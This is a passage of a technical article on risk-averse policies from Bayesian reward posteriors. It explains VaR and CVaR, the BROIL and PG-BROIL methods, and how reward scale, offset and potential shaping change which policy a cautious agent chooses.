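# Risk-averse policies from Bayesian reward posteriors: how they depend on the scale and offset of the rewards

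## Reward posteriors, value-at-risk and CVaR

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns to act so as to collect reward. Risk-averse planning over a reward posterior is an approach for agents that are uncertain what the reward is. The agent uses demonstrations of a task, or a person's preferences between two ways of doing it, to infer a probability distribution over reward functions, which give numerical scores to what is good and bad in the task. It then chooses behaviour that would do tolerably well even if one of the less favourable reward functions were the true one. How well the behaviour does in such cases is usually measured by value-at-risk (VaR) and conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which come from finance and describe the bad end of a distribution of gains and losses.

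Reward functions, unlike money, have no fixed unit or zero. Doubling every reward in a task does not change which behaviour is best, and adding a constant often does not either. Evidence about behaviour may therefore leave the scale and offset of the rewards undetermined. A risk measure compares numbers across reward functions, so its results may depend on both. Work on these methods has rarely focused on how much risk-averse choices depend on scale and offset, or on whether one can remove that dependence.

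### Decision processes and returns

The Markov decision process is the standard model of sequential decisions with random outcomes. It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function r and a discount factor gamma in [0, 1). A policy gives a probability to each action in each state. Its return is the expected sum of rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by gamma^t. For example, at gamma = 0.95, a reward of 1 at every step forever gives a return of 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20.

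Writing down r by hand can be hard even for someone who performs the task well. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, took highway driving as their example: a driver trades off following distance, speed, choice of lane and much else, and although both could drive competently, they did not believe they could state the weights with confidence. They assumed instead that the reward in a state s is a weighted sum of known features, r(s) = w · phi(s). The vector phi(s) records such things as whether the car has just hit another one or is in the middle lane, and w holds the unknown weights. Since the weights do not change over time, they come out of the expectation:

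return = E[sum over t of gamma^t w · phi(s_t)] = w · E[sum over t of gamma^t phi(s_t)] = w · mu

The vector mu holds the policy's expected feature counts, which measure how much of each feature the policy accumulates on average, with later occurrences discounted. It depends on the policy and the environment but not on the reward, so one can score a policy under a thousand candidate rewards by estimating mu once and computing a thousand dot products. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) point out in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* that the linear form still allows features that are complex nonlinear functions of the state, and that it can represent any reward function if each state-action pair has its own feature.

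Suppose an agent picks one of two policies at random at the start, the first with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p, and follows it throughout. Abbeel and Ng observed that the mixture's feature counts are then the weighted average of the two policies' feature counts, and its return under any given reward is the same weighted average of their returns.

### From behaviour to a distribution over rewards

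Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of finding the reward that a given behaviour optimizes. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell characterized the set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, and this set is usually infinite. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrated this ambiguity with a four-state process. In state s1, the expert's preferred action leads back to s1 with probability 0.4 and to s2 or s3 with probability 0.3 each. A high reward at any one of these three states would explain the choice. Since no single explanation is justified, they concluded that the agent should hold a probability distribution over the possible reward functions.

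A reward posterior comes from ordinary Bayesian updating. The prior gives each candidate reward function a probability before any evidence. The likelihood is the probability of the expert's observed actions if that candidate were the true reward, assuming that the expert picks better actions more often but not infallibly. The posterior is the prior times the likelihood, rescaled to sum to one. It rarely has a convenient formula, so in practice it is approximated by Markov chain Monte Carlo, which moves through the space of reward functions and visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. This produces a list of N sampled rewards, each with weight 1/N. Brown and colleagues used lists of 2,000.

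The simplest way to use such a list is to average it. Ramachandran and Amir proved that an optimal policy for the mean reward function minimizes the expected shortfall from the best attainable value. This works because returns are linear in the reward, so a policy's average return over the posterior equals its return under the average reward. Planning only for the mean greatly reduces computation, but it discards all information about disagreement between the candidates. Two posteriors with the same mean lead to the same policy, even if the candidates nearly coincide in one and disagree in the other about whether some action is excellent or disastrous.

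To capture the disagreement among rewards, we can hold the policy fixed and let the reward vary. The policy has one return under each sampled reward, so its return is a random variable X. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) describes the distribution of X as induced by the policy and the reward distribution together.

X reflects only uncertainty about the reward function. Each return is an expectation, so it already averages over chance in the environment. If the reward function is known for certain, an action that yields 0 or 20 on the toss of a fair coin has a return of 10. X is then the constant 10, and the action carries no risk in this sense. An action that yields exactly 10 under one reward hypothesis and exactly 0 under another is risky, even though it involves no chance in the environment. Brown and colleagues use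 the customary terms, aleatoric risk for chance in the transitions and epistemic risk for ignorance of the reward. They also distinguish their work from methods that assume a risk-averse demonstrator and try to reproduce that person's attitude to chance.

The discussion from here on uses an example with two equally likely reward functions, R1 and R2, and an agent that can take a risky action or a safe one. Under R1, the risky action returns 10 and the safe action returns 4. Under R2, they return 0 and 3. The risky action is therefore better by 6 under R1, and the safe action is better by 3 under R2. The agent takes the risky action with probability p.

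### Value-at-risk and its tail average

Value-at-risk at level alpha is the largest return that a policy reaches or exceeds with probability at least alpha over the reward posterior. At alpha = 0.95, it leaves out the worst 5% of the posterior.

VaR's disregard for the worst outcomes is also a weakness. At alpha = 0.5, the risky action has a VaR of 10, since it returns 10 with probability one half, and the safe action has a VaR of 4. If the risky action returned −1,000 under R2 instead of 0, its VaR would still be 10. With the original rewards, increasing alpha from 0.5 to 0.51 lowers the risky action's VaR from 10 to 0. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) criticizes VaR because it does not measure how bad outcomes are beyond the threshold and because, for discrete distributions, it can jump when alpha increases slightly. Brown and colleagues,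 citing Delage and Mannor, add that finding the policy with the highest VaR in a decision process with uncertain rewards is NP-hard, so no known algorithm stays fast on large problems.

CVaR is the average return over the worst (1 − alpha) share of the posterior. It never exceeds VaR, and it depends on every outcome in the tail. When X has a continuous distribution, CVaR equals the conditional mean E[X | X ≤ VaR], but with a finite list of sampled rewards this formula can be badly wrong. In the example at alpha = 0.5, the VaR of the risky action is 10, every outcome is at or below 10, and the conditional mean is (10 + 0)/2 = 5. For the safe action it is 3.5. These are the plain averages, so an agent that used the continuous formula here would make the same choice as a risk-neutral agent.

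Rockafellar and Uryasev supplied a formula that avoids this. They introduced it for continuous losses in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk* (2000), and their 2002 paper extended it to distributions of any kind. For returns, where higher is better, it reads:

CVaR = max over sigma of { sigma − E[(sigma − X)+] / (1 − alpha) }

Here (y)+ means y if y is positive and 0 otherwise, so E[(sigma − X)+] is the average amount by which the return falls short of a threshold sigma. Javed and colleagues derive the formula by setting sigma equal to VaR and writing the conditional mean as sigma − E[sigma − X | X ≤ sigma]. Conditioning on an event means dividing by its probability, and for a continuous distribution the probability that X ≤ VaR is exactly 1 − alpha, which gives the expression in braces. With sampled rewards that probability can be larger (in the example it is 1, where 1 − alpha is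 0.5), and then the conditional mean is no longer the CVaR. The formula still holds because it always divides by 1 − alpha.

The sigma that maximizes the expression is also the threshold. When sigma increases by a small amount, the first term grows by that amount, and the term after the minus sign grows by the same amount times P(X < sigma)/(1 − alpha). The expression therefore rises while less than a share 1 − alpha of the posterior lies below sigma, and falls once more than that share does. For the risky action at alpha = 0.5, any sigma between 0 and 10 gives an expected shortfall of sigma/2, which becomes sigma when divided by 0.5. The expression is therefore 0 over the whole interval and negative outside it, so the CVaR is 0. For the safe action, any sigma between 3 and 4 gives the maximum, 3. With N samples, the expression is piecewise linear in sigma, so it is enough to try the N sampled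 returns, as Javed and colleagues note.

The boundary of the tail often falls within a sample's probability weight. Uryasev's lecture slides, *Conditional Value-at-Risk (CVaR)*, give an example with six equally likely losses. At alpha = 2/3 the tail holds exactly the two largest losses, and CVaR is their average. At alpha = 7/12 the tail has probability 5/12, or two and a half scenarios, so the two largest losses get weight 2/5 each and the third largest gets 1/5. Rockafellar and Uryasev call this splitting the atom. The split matters a good deal with a handful of samples but little with 2,000 equally weighted reward samples, where CVaR at alpha = 0.95 is the mean of the 100 lowest returns. Once 1 − alpha is no larger than the weight of the least likely sample, CVaR is the worst return and the method coincides with worst-case planning. In the two-reward example this happens at alpha = 0.5,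 and any higher alpha gives the same CVaR.

Rockafellar and Uryasev also showed that CVaR is a coherent risk measure, meaning it has four properties that one would want of any measure of risk. Two of them concern zero points and units. Adding the same constant to every outcome adds that constant to CVaR, and multiplying every outcome by the same positive factor multiplies CVaR by that factor.

Notation varies between papers, which can cause mistakes. For Brown and colleagues, alpha is the confidence level, typically 0.9 or more, and the tail has size 1 − alpha. Elsewhere, alpha is the size of the tail. *Distributional Portfolio Optimization (DPO)* (2026) states the same theorem with the factor 1/alpha, so its 0.05 corresponds to 0.95 in Brown and colleagues' notation. The two conventions agree at 0.5. From here on, alpha is always the confidence level. Finance papers also mostly measure losses,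 so the bad tail is at the high end and the formula becomes a minimum. Ramachandran and Amir use alpha for their confidence in the expert, which is now usually called the inverse temperature, beta.

### Weighing the average against the tail

An agent that maximizes CVaR alone pays no attention to how well it does outside the tail. Brown and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that decides never to merge onto a busy highway. How much caution makes sense depends on the stakes, and they contrast a car that meets an unfamiliar object on the road with a robot vacuum cleaner that meets an unfamiliar pattern on the floor. Their soft-robust objective leaves the balance to the user:

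lambda × (mean return) + (1 − lambda) × CVaR

At lambda = 1 the agent is risk-neutral and plans for the mean reward. At lambda = 0 only the tail counts.

| Action | Return under R1 | Return under R2 | Mean | CVaR at alpha = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Safe | 4 | 3 | 3.5 | 3 |

In the two-reward example, the risky action scores 5 lambda and the safe action scores 3.5 lambda + 3(1 − lambda) = 3 + 0.5 lambda. The scores are equal at lambda = 2/3, and the agent switches from the safe action to the risky one as lambda rises above that value.

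Randomizing does not help here. If the agent takes the risky action with probability p, its expected return is 4 + 6p under R1 and 3 − 3p under R2. These expectations average over the agent's own randomization, before CVaR is computed over the rewards. R2 gives the lower return at every p, so CVaR is 3 − 3p. The mean is 3.5 + 1.5p, and the soft-robust objective is 3 + 0.5 lambda + (4.5 lambda − 3)p. This is linear in p, so its maximum is at p = 0 or p = 1, except at lambda = 2/3, where every p is equally good. A mixture can do better than both pure actions only if the reward with the lower return changes as p varies.

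Lowering alpha makes the agent less risk-averse, much as raising lambda does. At alpha = 0.25, the tail covers three quarters of the posterior, all of R2 and half of R1. The CVaR of the risky action is then (0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 10)/0.75 = 10/3, and that of the safe action is (0.5 × 3 + 0.25 × 4)/0.75 = 10/3. The agent is therefore indifferent between the two actions under pure CVaR at alpha = 0.25, as it is under the soft-robust objective at lambda = 2/3 and alpha = 0.5.

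All of these thresholds come from comparing returns under R1 with returns under R2. Suppose we add 1 to the reward at every step under R2. With gamma at 0.95, this raises every return under R2 by 20, so the risky action now returns 20 and the safe action 23. The safe action is still better by 3 under R2, and the returns under R1 are unchanged. Which action does an agent that maximizes CVaR now choose?

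## Algorithms that bound or optimize risk over sampled rewards

Adding 20 to both returns under R2 switches the agent's choice from the safe action to the risky one, although it doesn't change which action is better under each reward. Each action now has its lower return under R1, so at alpha = 0.5 the CVaR is 10 for the risky action and 4 for the safe one.

The algorithms below, which date from 2017 to 2021, do this kind of arithmetic over many sampled rewards, sometimes hundreds of thousands. The earliest ones bound the risk of a given policy, and the later ones search for a policy with low risk.

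### A confidence bound on regret

Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, bound a policy's regret to the optimum, which is the best attainable return under a reward minus the policy's return under that reward. Their motivating example is a hospital robot that has learned from demonstrations how to lift a patient out of bed. Before relying on the robot, the staff would want to know how far its policy might fall short of the best one. Because high regret is bad, the bad tail is the upper one, and VaR at level alpha is here the smallest number that the regret stays at or below with probability at least alpha.

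The weights w and 10w have the same optimal policies, but regret is ten times as large under 10w. The same is true for any positive factor, so a bound on regret is meaningful only if the scale is fixed. Brown and Niekum fixed the scale by requiring the absolute values of the weights to sum to 1 (a unit L1 norm).

Requiring the reward weights w to have unit L1 norm already gives a crude bound on regret. Let d be the demonstrator's expected feature counts minus the policy's. If the demonstrator is optimal, the regret is w · d, which is at most the largest absolute entry of d. The worst reward puts all its weight on the feature where the two policies differ most. But that reward may be very implausible given the demonstrations, and the bound also requires accurate feature counts.

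Brown and Niekum's own bound uses the posterior instead, in four steps.

1. Sample N weight vectors from the posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo, keeping every proposal at unit L1 norm. The likelihood of action a in state s is proportional to exp(beta × Q*(s, a)), where Q*(s, a) is the return from taking a and acting optimally afterwards. Each proposal therefore requires solving the whole decision process.
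2. Compute the policy's regret under each sampled reward.
3. Sort the N regrets from lowest to highest.
4. Return the regret at position k in the sorted list, where k = ⌈N alpha + z √(N alpha (1 − alpha)) − 1/2⌉ and z is 1.645 for 95% confidence.

The formula for k allows for the finite number of samples. The number of sampled regrets below the true VaR is roughly binomial, with mean N alpha and standard deviation √(N alpha (1 − alpha)). Moving up the sorted list by 1.645 standard deviations makes the true VaR unlikely to exceed the returned value. In a companion paper, *Toward Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Robot Learning from Demonstration* (2017), the same two researchers ran the chain for 10,000 steps, dropped the first 100 and kept every 20th, leaving 495 samples. At alpha = 0.95, the formula then picks the 478th regret, whereas the plain quantile would be the 471st. At alpha = 0.99,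 it picks the 494th, the second largest.

The 95% covers only this sampling error, not a wrong prior or a wrong model of the demonstrator. It also relies on a normal approximation, whose error the companion paper bounds by 0.7655/√(N alpha (1 − alpha)). With N = 495 samples and alpha = 0.95, the bound is about 0.16, well above the 5% failure rate the method is meant to guarantee. The actual error may be much smaller, and exact binomial probabilities would avoid the approximation.

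The experiments are more reassuring. Brown and Niekum generated 200 random 9-by-9 gridworlds with eight kinds of terrain and evaluated the policy that was optimal for the most probable reward. With optimal demonstrations, the VaR bound was almost always above the true regret and much tighter than the feature-count bound. When the demonstrator acted at random 20% of the time, the bounds remained accurate for beta above 1 and up to 10. They often underestimated the true regret at beta = 50, which assumes that the demonstrator is nearly infallible.

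In the two-reward example, the safe action has a regret of 6 under R1 and 0 under R2, and the risky action has a regret of 0 under R1 and 3 under R2. At alpha = 0.95, the VaR of regret is 6 for the safe action and 3 for the risky one. The risky action is therefore the more cautious choice by regret, although the safe action has the better CVaR of return with the original rewards.

The companion paper also used the bound to improve policies. Starting from a given policy, Brown and Niekum changed the action in one state at a time, kept the change that lowered the bound most, and repeated this until no change lowered it further. In a small gridworld where one demonstration had left the reward for red squares uncertain, the resulting policy avoided them. They also used the bound to decide when a robot has seen enough demonstrations. In another gridworld, the bound fell below 0.0074 after two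 demonstrations, while the feature-count bound needed three. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), by Brown, Cui and Niekum, used the VaR of regret to choose which demonstrations to ask for.

Brown and Niekum noticed that their likelihood tends to be higher for shaped rewards, which are given along the way to a goal, than for sparse ones with the same optimal policy. They suggested looking for a likelihood that is nearly the same for both. Computation was the more pressing obstacle, because solving a decision process for every proposed reward is practical only in small problems.

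### Sampling rewards for video games

On an Atari game, that inner step is a full run of reinforcement learning. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* that a single posterior sample would take more than ten hours. Their method, Bayesian Reward Extrapolation (Bayesian REX), avoids the inner step by learning from preferences between demonstrations.

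The likelihood is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons. If a judge prefers trajectory j to trajectory i, a reward function R gives that judgement the probability

exp(beta R(j)) / (exp(beta R(i)) + exp(beta R(j)))

where R(j) is the sum of the rewards along trajectory j. Evaluating this takes two sums and no planning. It does not even require access to the game, only the recorded demonstrations.

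The reward function is a neural network, and sampling all its weights would still be slow. Brown and colleagues therefore train the network once and then freeze everything except the last layer. In training, they combine the preference data with four tasks that need no human labels:

- predicting which action led from one frame to the next;
- predicting the next frame from the current one and the action;
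- predicting how many steps separate two frames;
- reconstructing the frame from its encoding.

These tasks are meant to keep the network from fitting only the few available preferences and so missing features that matter to the true reward. The network learns 64 features phi(s). The reward is again w · phi(s), and the sampler changes only w.

Because the features are fixed, they need to be summed along each demonstration only once. With 12 demonstrations and 64 features, evaluating a new proposal for w then takes 12 dot products, or 768 multiplications. The 12 demonstrations form 66 pairs, and with 66 preference labels Brown and colleagues drew 100,000 sampled rewards in about five minutes on a laptop without using its graphics processor, not counting the time to train the features.

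Evaluating a policy takes just as little computation. Once the researchers have estimated its expected feature counts, a single matrix product gives its return under every sampled reward. They sort these returns and report the 5% quantile as a lower bound with 95% confidence. They call it the 0.05-VaR, which is VaR at alpha = 0.95 in the notation used here. Unlike Brown and Niekum, they don't correct for sampling error. If the 200,000 samples in their Atari experiments were independent, the correction would move the bound by only about 160 places in the sorted list.

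The method now bounds return instead of regret. Computing regret would require finding the best attainable return under every sampled reward, which would require the reinforcement learning that the method avoids. To make returns comparable, Brown and colleagues scale each weight vector to a unit L2 norm, so that the squares of the weights sum to 1.

Bayesian REX measures risk but does not optimize it. Brown and colleagues trained ordinary reinforcement learning agents on either the posterior mean reward or the most probable reward. Both agents beat the best demonstration in all five games. In Breakout, where the best demonstration scored 32, they averaged 390.7 and 393.1. These scores are evidence that the learned rewards are good, but not evidence about risk-averse planning, because the training used no risk measure.

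The quantile also serves to flag policies that look good only on average. In one test, Brown and colleagues generated four human demonstrations of Beam Rider, each in a deliberately different style. All four lasted 1,000 steps, so none could gain by lasting longer. The lower bounds were 5.8 for good play, 4.5 for bad play, 2.4 for pretending to play while avoiding hitting enemies, and 0.8 for seeking out enemy fire. The true scores were in the same order. The method also flagged Atari agents that do nothing.

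The lower bound can also make a good policy look risky. The Breakout policy trained on the most probable reward scored 401 in the real game, yet its lower bound was −370.2, against a posterior mean of 98.2. No demonstration had played nearly as well, so the data didn't establish whether such play was good. The lower bound rose to 289.1 after the researchers added one run of this policy, ranked above the other demonstrations, and one run of a policy that does nothing, ranked below them.

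In small gridworlds, where both approaches are feasible, ordinary Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning did significantly better than Bayesian REX, which learns from preferences, when it had more than five optimal demonstrations. Bayesian REX did better when the demonstrations were suboptimal but ranked.

### From evaluating a policy to finding one

Hill climbing can search for a cautious policy by maximizing the VaR bound directly, but it can get stuck, and the difficulty is inherent in VaR. With 2,000 equally weighted samples and alpha = 0.95, VaR is the 101st lowest return, so a policy that maximizes it may do arbitrarily badly under 100 of the rewards. For any fixed choice of those 100, finding the best policy for the remaining 1,900 is easy, but there are about 10^171 ways to choose them. That count alone does not prove that the problem is hard, so Delage and Mannor's NP-hardness result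 is needed to establish this.

CVaR is the average of the 100 lowest returns, which is also the smallest average return over any set of 100 samples. Each such average is linear in the policy's feature counts, and a minimum of linear functions is concave. CVaR can therefore have a flat top but no separate local peaks, so a solver that keeps improving the policy cannot get stuck below the maximum.

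Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning (BROIL), the method of the 2020 paper by Brown and colleagues that introduced the soft-robust objective for this setting, turns the problem into a linear program. The unknowns are the state-action occupancies u(s, a), the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes action a in state s. They must be non-negative and satisfy one equation per state:

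sum over a of u(s, a) = (probability of starting in s) + gamma × (discounted flow into s from all states and actions)

Any u that satisfies these equations belongs to some policy, and dividing u(s, a) by the total for state s gives the probability with which that policy takes a. The return under sampled reward R_i is R_i · u, where R_i lists the reward of every state-action pair. To handle the CVaR term, the program also includes the threshold sigma and a shortfall z_i for each sample:

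maximize lambda × (mean of R_i · u) + (1 − lambda) × (sigma − (sum of z_i) / (N (1 − alpha)))

subject to z_i ≥ sigma − R_i · u and z_i ≥ 0

The objective subtracts the z_i, so at the optimum each z_i equals the amount by which the return falls short of the threshold sigma, or zero if there is no shortfall. This reproduces the Rockafellar-Uryasev formula, and the solver finds the policy and sigma together.

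In the two-reward example, with alpha = 0.5 and lambda = 0, the program maximizes sigma − z_1 − z_2 subject to z_1 ≥ sigma − (4 + 6p) and z_2 ≥ sigma − (3 − 3p), where the shortfalls z_1 and z_2 are nonnegative. One solution is p = 0 and sigma = 3 with both shortfalls zero, which corresponds to the safe action, whose CVaR is 3.

Brown and colleagues solved a 60-by-60 gridworld, with 3,600 states, in an average of 119 seconds on a laptop. They compare this with the two hours an earlier CVaR method took on a gridworld of similar size, but that method solves a different problem, in which the reward is known and the risk comes from random transitions. The 119 seconds also exclude the time taken to sample the posterior. They sampled it with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which solves a decision process for every proposal, so on large problems sampling may take longer than the optimization.

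Their posterior samples have a unit L2 norm. The choice of norm affects how rewards compare. For example, the weight vectors (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) both have a unit L1 norm. Rescaling them to a unit L2 norm changes the second to about (0.71, 0.71), which multiplies every return under it by about 1.41 and leaves returns under the first unchanged.

The linear program can use other measures of performance in place of return, such as the margin over the demonstrator. The researchers tested both versions on small problems, one about replacing machine parts and one with an ambiguous demonstration in a gridworld. The approach needs a finite set of states and known transition probabilities, which rules out most robotics problems.

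### Gradient steps weighted towards the tail

Javed and colleagues removed both requirements with PG-BROIL, a policy gradient version of BROIL. Policy gradient methods run the current policy, estimate which of its actions led to better results than usual, and adjust its parameters to make those actions more likely. PG-BROIL repeats the following steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its trajectories.
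2. Score the same trajectories under all N sampled rewards, which gives an estimated return v_i for each. This takes more computation but no additional interaction with the environment.
3. Try each v_i as the threshold sigma and keep the one that maximizes the CVaR formula.
4. Take a gradient step in which sampled reward i has weight (1/N) × (lambda + (1 − lambda)/(1 − alpha)) if v_i ≤ sigma, and lambda/N otherwise.

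With 20 samples, alpha = 0.95 and lambda = 0.8, the reward with the lowest return gets a weight of 0.24, and each of the others gets 0.04. The weights sum to 1, so this step is an ordinary policy gradient step for a single reward function, the weighted average of the samples. As the policy changes, a different sample can have the lowest return, and the larger weight then moves to that sample.

Step 3 can give the wrong gradient when two values of sigma tie, as the two-reward example shows. At p = 0.5 and alpha = 0.5, the returns are 7 under R1 and 1.5 under R2, and setting sigma to either value gives a CVaR of 1.5. With sigma = 1.5, only R2 is in the tail, and the gradient with respect to p is −3, which is correct because CVaR equals 3 − 3p. With sigma = 7, both rewards satisfy v_i ≤ sigma, and the gradient is 2 × (0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 3) = +3, which pushes the agent towards the risky action.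 Ties occur whenever the tail contains a whole number of equally weighted samples, as it does with 20 samples at alpha = 0.95. Choosing the lowest of the tied values avoids the error. The rule is also inexact when the boundary of the tail falls within a sample's weight, because it counts that sample in full instead of splitting it. Javed and colleagues describe their gradient as approximate.

PG-BROIL was first tested on tasks with a known prior over rewards. In one, a simulated point robot had to reach a goal and could take a shortcut through grey terrain. The shortcut was favourable on average but carried a very large penalty with probability 0.05. At high lambda the robot went straight through, and at low lambda it took a longer path around nearly all of the grey terrain. At lambda = 0, training became unstable, and the resulting policy had both a worse mean return and a worse CVaR than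 the policy for lambda = 0.2, even though the objective at lambda = 0 is CVaR alone.

Javed and colleagues suspect that the abrupt cutoff at sigma is the cause. At lambda = 0, a sample outside the tail has no weight, so a small change in the policy can replace the training reward entirely. However, they got similar results when they replaced CVaR with the entropic risk measure, which weights rewards smoothly and has no cutoff, so their own check does not clearly support this explanation. For a return X, the entropic risk measure is −(1/k) log E[exp(−kX)], where a higher k means more risk aversion. Unlike with CVaR, the choice of policy depends on the unit that all the rewards share, since doubling every return has the same effect on that choice as doubling k. Javed and colleagues used k = 0.001 in one task and k = 1 in another.

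### The TrashBot experiment

TrashBot is their main test of learning from ambiguous preferences. A simulated robot moves around a white area with a grey border and should pick up trash without entering the grey. It is given only three preference pairs, over trajectories that one of the researchers produced by remote control. The reward is a weighted sum of three features: being in the white region, being in the grey region, and picking up trash. Being in the white region is the most conspicuous feature and correlates with the preferences, but it is not what the person cares about.

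| Method | What it learns from the data | Trash collected | Steps in grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | The demonstrator's actions | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| GAIL | A policy hard to tell from the demonstrations | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| RAIL | As GAIL, with aversion to bad trajectories | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Preference-based RL | A policy for the single best-fitting reward | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Bayesian REX | A policy for the posterior mean reward | 1.6 | 1.2 |
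| PG-BROIL | A policy for the soft-robust objective | 8.4 | 0.1 |

These are averages over ten random seeds with 100 test episodes each. The comparison with Bayesian REX is the most informative, because both methods infer the posterior in the same way but use it differently. However, Javed and colleagues report PG-BROIL at lambda = 0.8, the best value they tried, while Bayesian REX always optimizes the mean reward and has no lambda to choose. In a separate appendix table, PG-BROIL collects 9.2 pieces of trash and spends 2.04 steps in grey, so its near-perfect avoidance of grey may not be stable. Javed and colleagues also found that PG-BROIL averaged a score of 23.9 on Atari Boxing, again with three preferences and the best lambda, while no other method exceeded 1.7, though they used only three seeds.

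The TrashBot experiment also tests a rather extreme kind of caution. According to the appendix, the researchers reduced the posterior to 20 samples, so at alpha = 0.95 the tail holds exactly one sample and CVaR is the worst return. The winning objective was therefore 80% mean return and 20% worst-case return over 20 rewards. The weights had a unit L1 norm, also according to the appendix, whereas the main text gives a unit L2 norm for a different experiment, a simulated robot arm.

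Javed and colleagues attribute the result to the white feature. The mean reward gave white and trash roughly equal weight, so the Bayesian REX robot could collect reward just by staying in the white region. Some sampled rewards gave white a negative weight, and under those, staying there would reduce the robot's reward.

Writing out the return suggests a somewhat different explanation. Suppose that every position is either white or grey, as the description of the area implies. Over a 100-step episode, the return is then

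100 × w_white + (steps in grey) × (w_grey − w_white) + (pieces of trash) × w_trash

The first term is the same for every policy. An agent that fully optimized the mean reward would still pick up trash, since each piece adds w_trash regardless of the weight on white. The poor result of Bayesian REX is therefore probably due partly to training, in which the reward for trash may have been hard to detect against the steady reward for being in white.

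For PG-BROIL the first term does matter, because it influences which sample has the lowest return. Since the term is multiplied by 100, the worst sample will usually have a low or negative weight on white. Javed and colleagues report the correlation between the weights on white and trash for only one seed. It was −0.46, so samples with a low weight on white tended to have a high weight on trash. Emphasizing the worst sample may therefore have improved the results mainly by making trash count for more during training. This is a conjecture, and the published data do not settle it.

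If so, the gain depended on an offset. Adding the same number to a sampled reward's w_white and w_grey changes the return of every 100-step episode by the same amount. This leaves the policy gradient for that reward unchanged, but it can move the reward into or out of the tail. A preference between two trajectories of equal length doesn't reveal the offset.

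## Equivalent rewards and what the data leave to the prior

The offset is one of several properties of a reward that demonstrations and preferences may not determine. This evidence can narrow the candidates to groups of equivalent rewards, but it often cannot distinguish the rewards within a group. When it cannot, those rewards have the same relative probabilities in the posterior as in the prior.

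### Scale, offset and potential shaping

Suppose that a policy has return v under a reward function R, in a task that never ends and has a discount factor below 1. Multiplying R by a positive factor c and adding a constant b at every step changes the return as follows:

R' = cR + b gives the return cv + b/(1 − gamma)

The second term is the same for every policy and c is positive, so R and R' rank policies in the same order. Setting c = 1, b = 1 and gamma = 0.95 gives the change that added 20 to both returns under R2.

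The equivalence of R and R' requires that the task never ends. If an episode stops after T steps and nothing follows, the constant adds b(1 − gamma^T)/(1 − gamma), which depends on T. At gamma = 0.95, b = 1 adds about 8.0 to an episode of 10 steps and 18.5 to one of 50. An agent that can influence when the episode ends would then have a reason to prolong it, so R' would no longer be equivalent to R.

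Potential shaping is a more general change. It uses a function Phi that gives each state a number, called its potential:

R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + gamma × Phi(s') − Phi(s)

In the discounted sum over a trajectory, the potential of each state after the first is added once and subtracted once, so only the first state's potential remains and the return becomes v − E[Phi(s_0)]. The policy does not affect the starting state, so the shift is again the same for all policies. A constant offset is the special case where Phi equals −b/(1 − gamma) everywhere. In tasks that end, terminal states must have zero potential (*Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, 2022), which rules out a constant nonzero potential.

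Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that these changes are nearly the only ones that preserve the ranking. Two reward functions rank all policies the same way if and only if they differ only by a positive factor, potential shaping and what they call S'-redistribution. S'-redistribution applies to rewards that depend on the next state, and raises the reward for one possible next state and lowers it for another without changing the action's expected reward. It leaves expected returns unchanged, so it plays no part in what follows.

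The equivalence class is this small because "all policies" includes randomized ones. Suppose three actions return 10, 6 and 0. Lowering the 6 to 1 doesn't change their order. But choosing between the first and third by a fair coin toss returns 5 on average, which is worse than 6 and better than 1. The ranking of all mixtures fixes the ratios of the gaps between returns, so only the unit and zero point remain free, as in von Neumann-Morgenstern utility theory. With only two actions there is a single gap, and only its sign matters. In the two-reward example, R1 is therefore equivalent to a reward under which the risky action returns 1 and the safe one 0.

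### Rewards that share only the best policy

The rewards with returns 10, 6, 0 and 10, 1, 0 do not rank all policies alike, but they have the same optimal policy. They belong to a larger class, which *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) characterizes exactly. Any function psi over the states can be the value function of another member of the class, provided the rewards are set so that E[R'(s, a, s') + gamma × psi(s')] equals psi(s) for every action that was optimal and is smaller than psi(s) for every other action. It can be smaller by any amount, so a mildly inferior action can become a disastrous one.

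The larger class only seems to conflict with an older result. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) showed that potential shaping preserves the optimal policy, and that any other added reward may lead to suboptimal policies unless one assumes more about the decision process. Ng and his co-workers looked for additions that are safe whatever the original reward is, while Skalse and his co-workers allowed the change to depend on the original reward. A short proof in *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that if adding F preserves the optimal policies for every reward, it also preserves the whole ranking of policies. Such an F must preserve the optimal policies for the reward that is zero everywhere, under which all policies are optimal. All policies must then be optimal under F alone, so they all have the same return under F. Adding F to any other reward therefore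 shifts every return by the same constant.

The larger class is too large for risk-averse planning. A cautious agent often settles on a policy that is optimal under none of its candidate rewards, so its choice depends on how each reward scores suboptimal policies. Suppose that two rewards are equally likely, and that three actions return 10, 6 and 0 under one and 0, 6 and 10 under the other. At alpha = 0.5, the middle action has the best CVaR, 6. If it returned 1 under both rewards, a coin toss between the other two actions would be better, with a CVaR of 5. The optimal action under each reward is the same in both cases, so data that identify only the optimal policy cannot determine which compromise is right. The two cases differ in real preferences, not in units.

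### What a noisy demonstrator reveals

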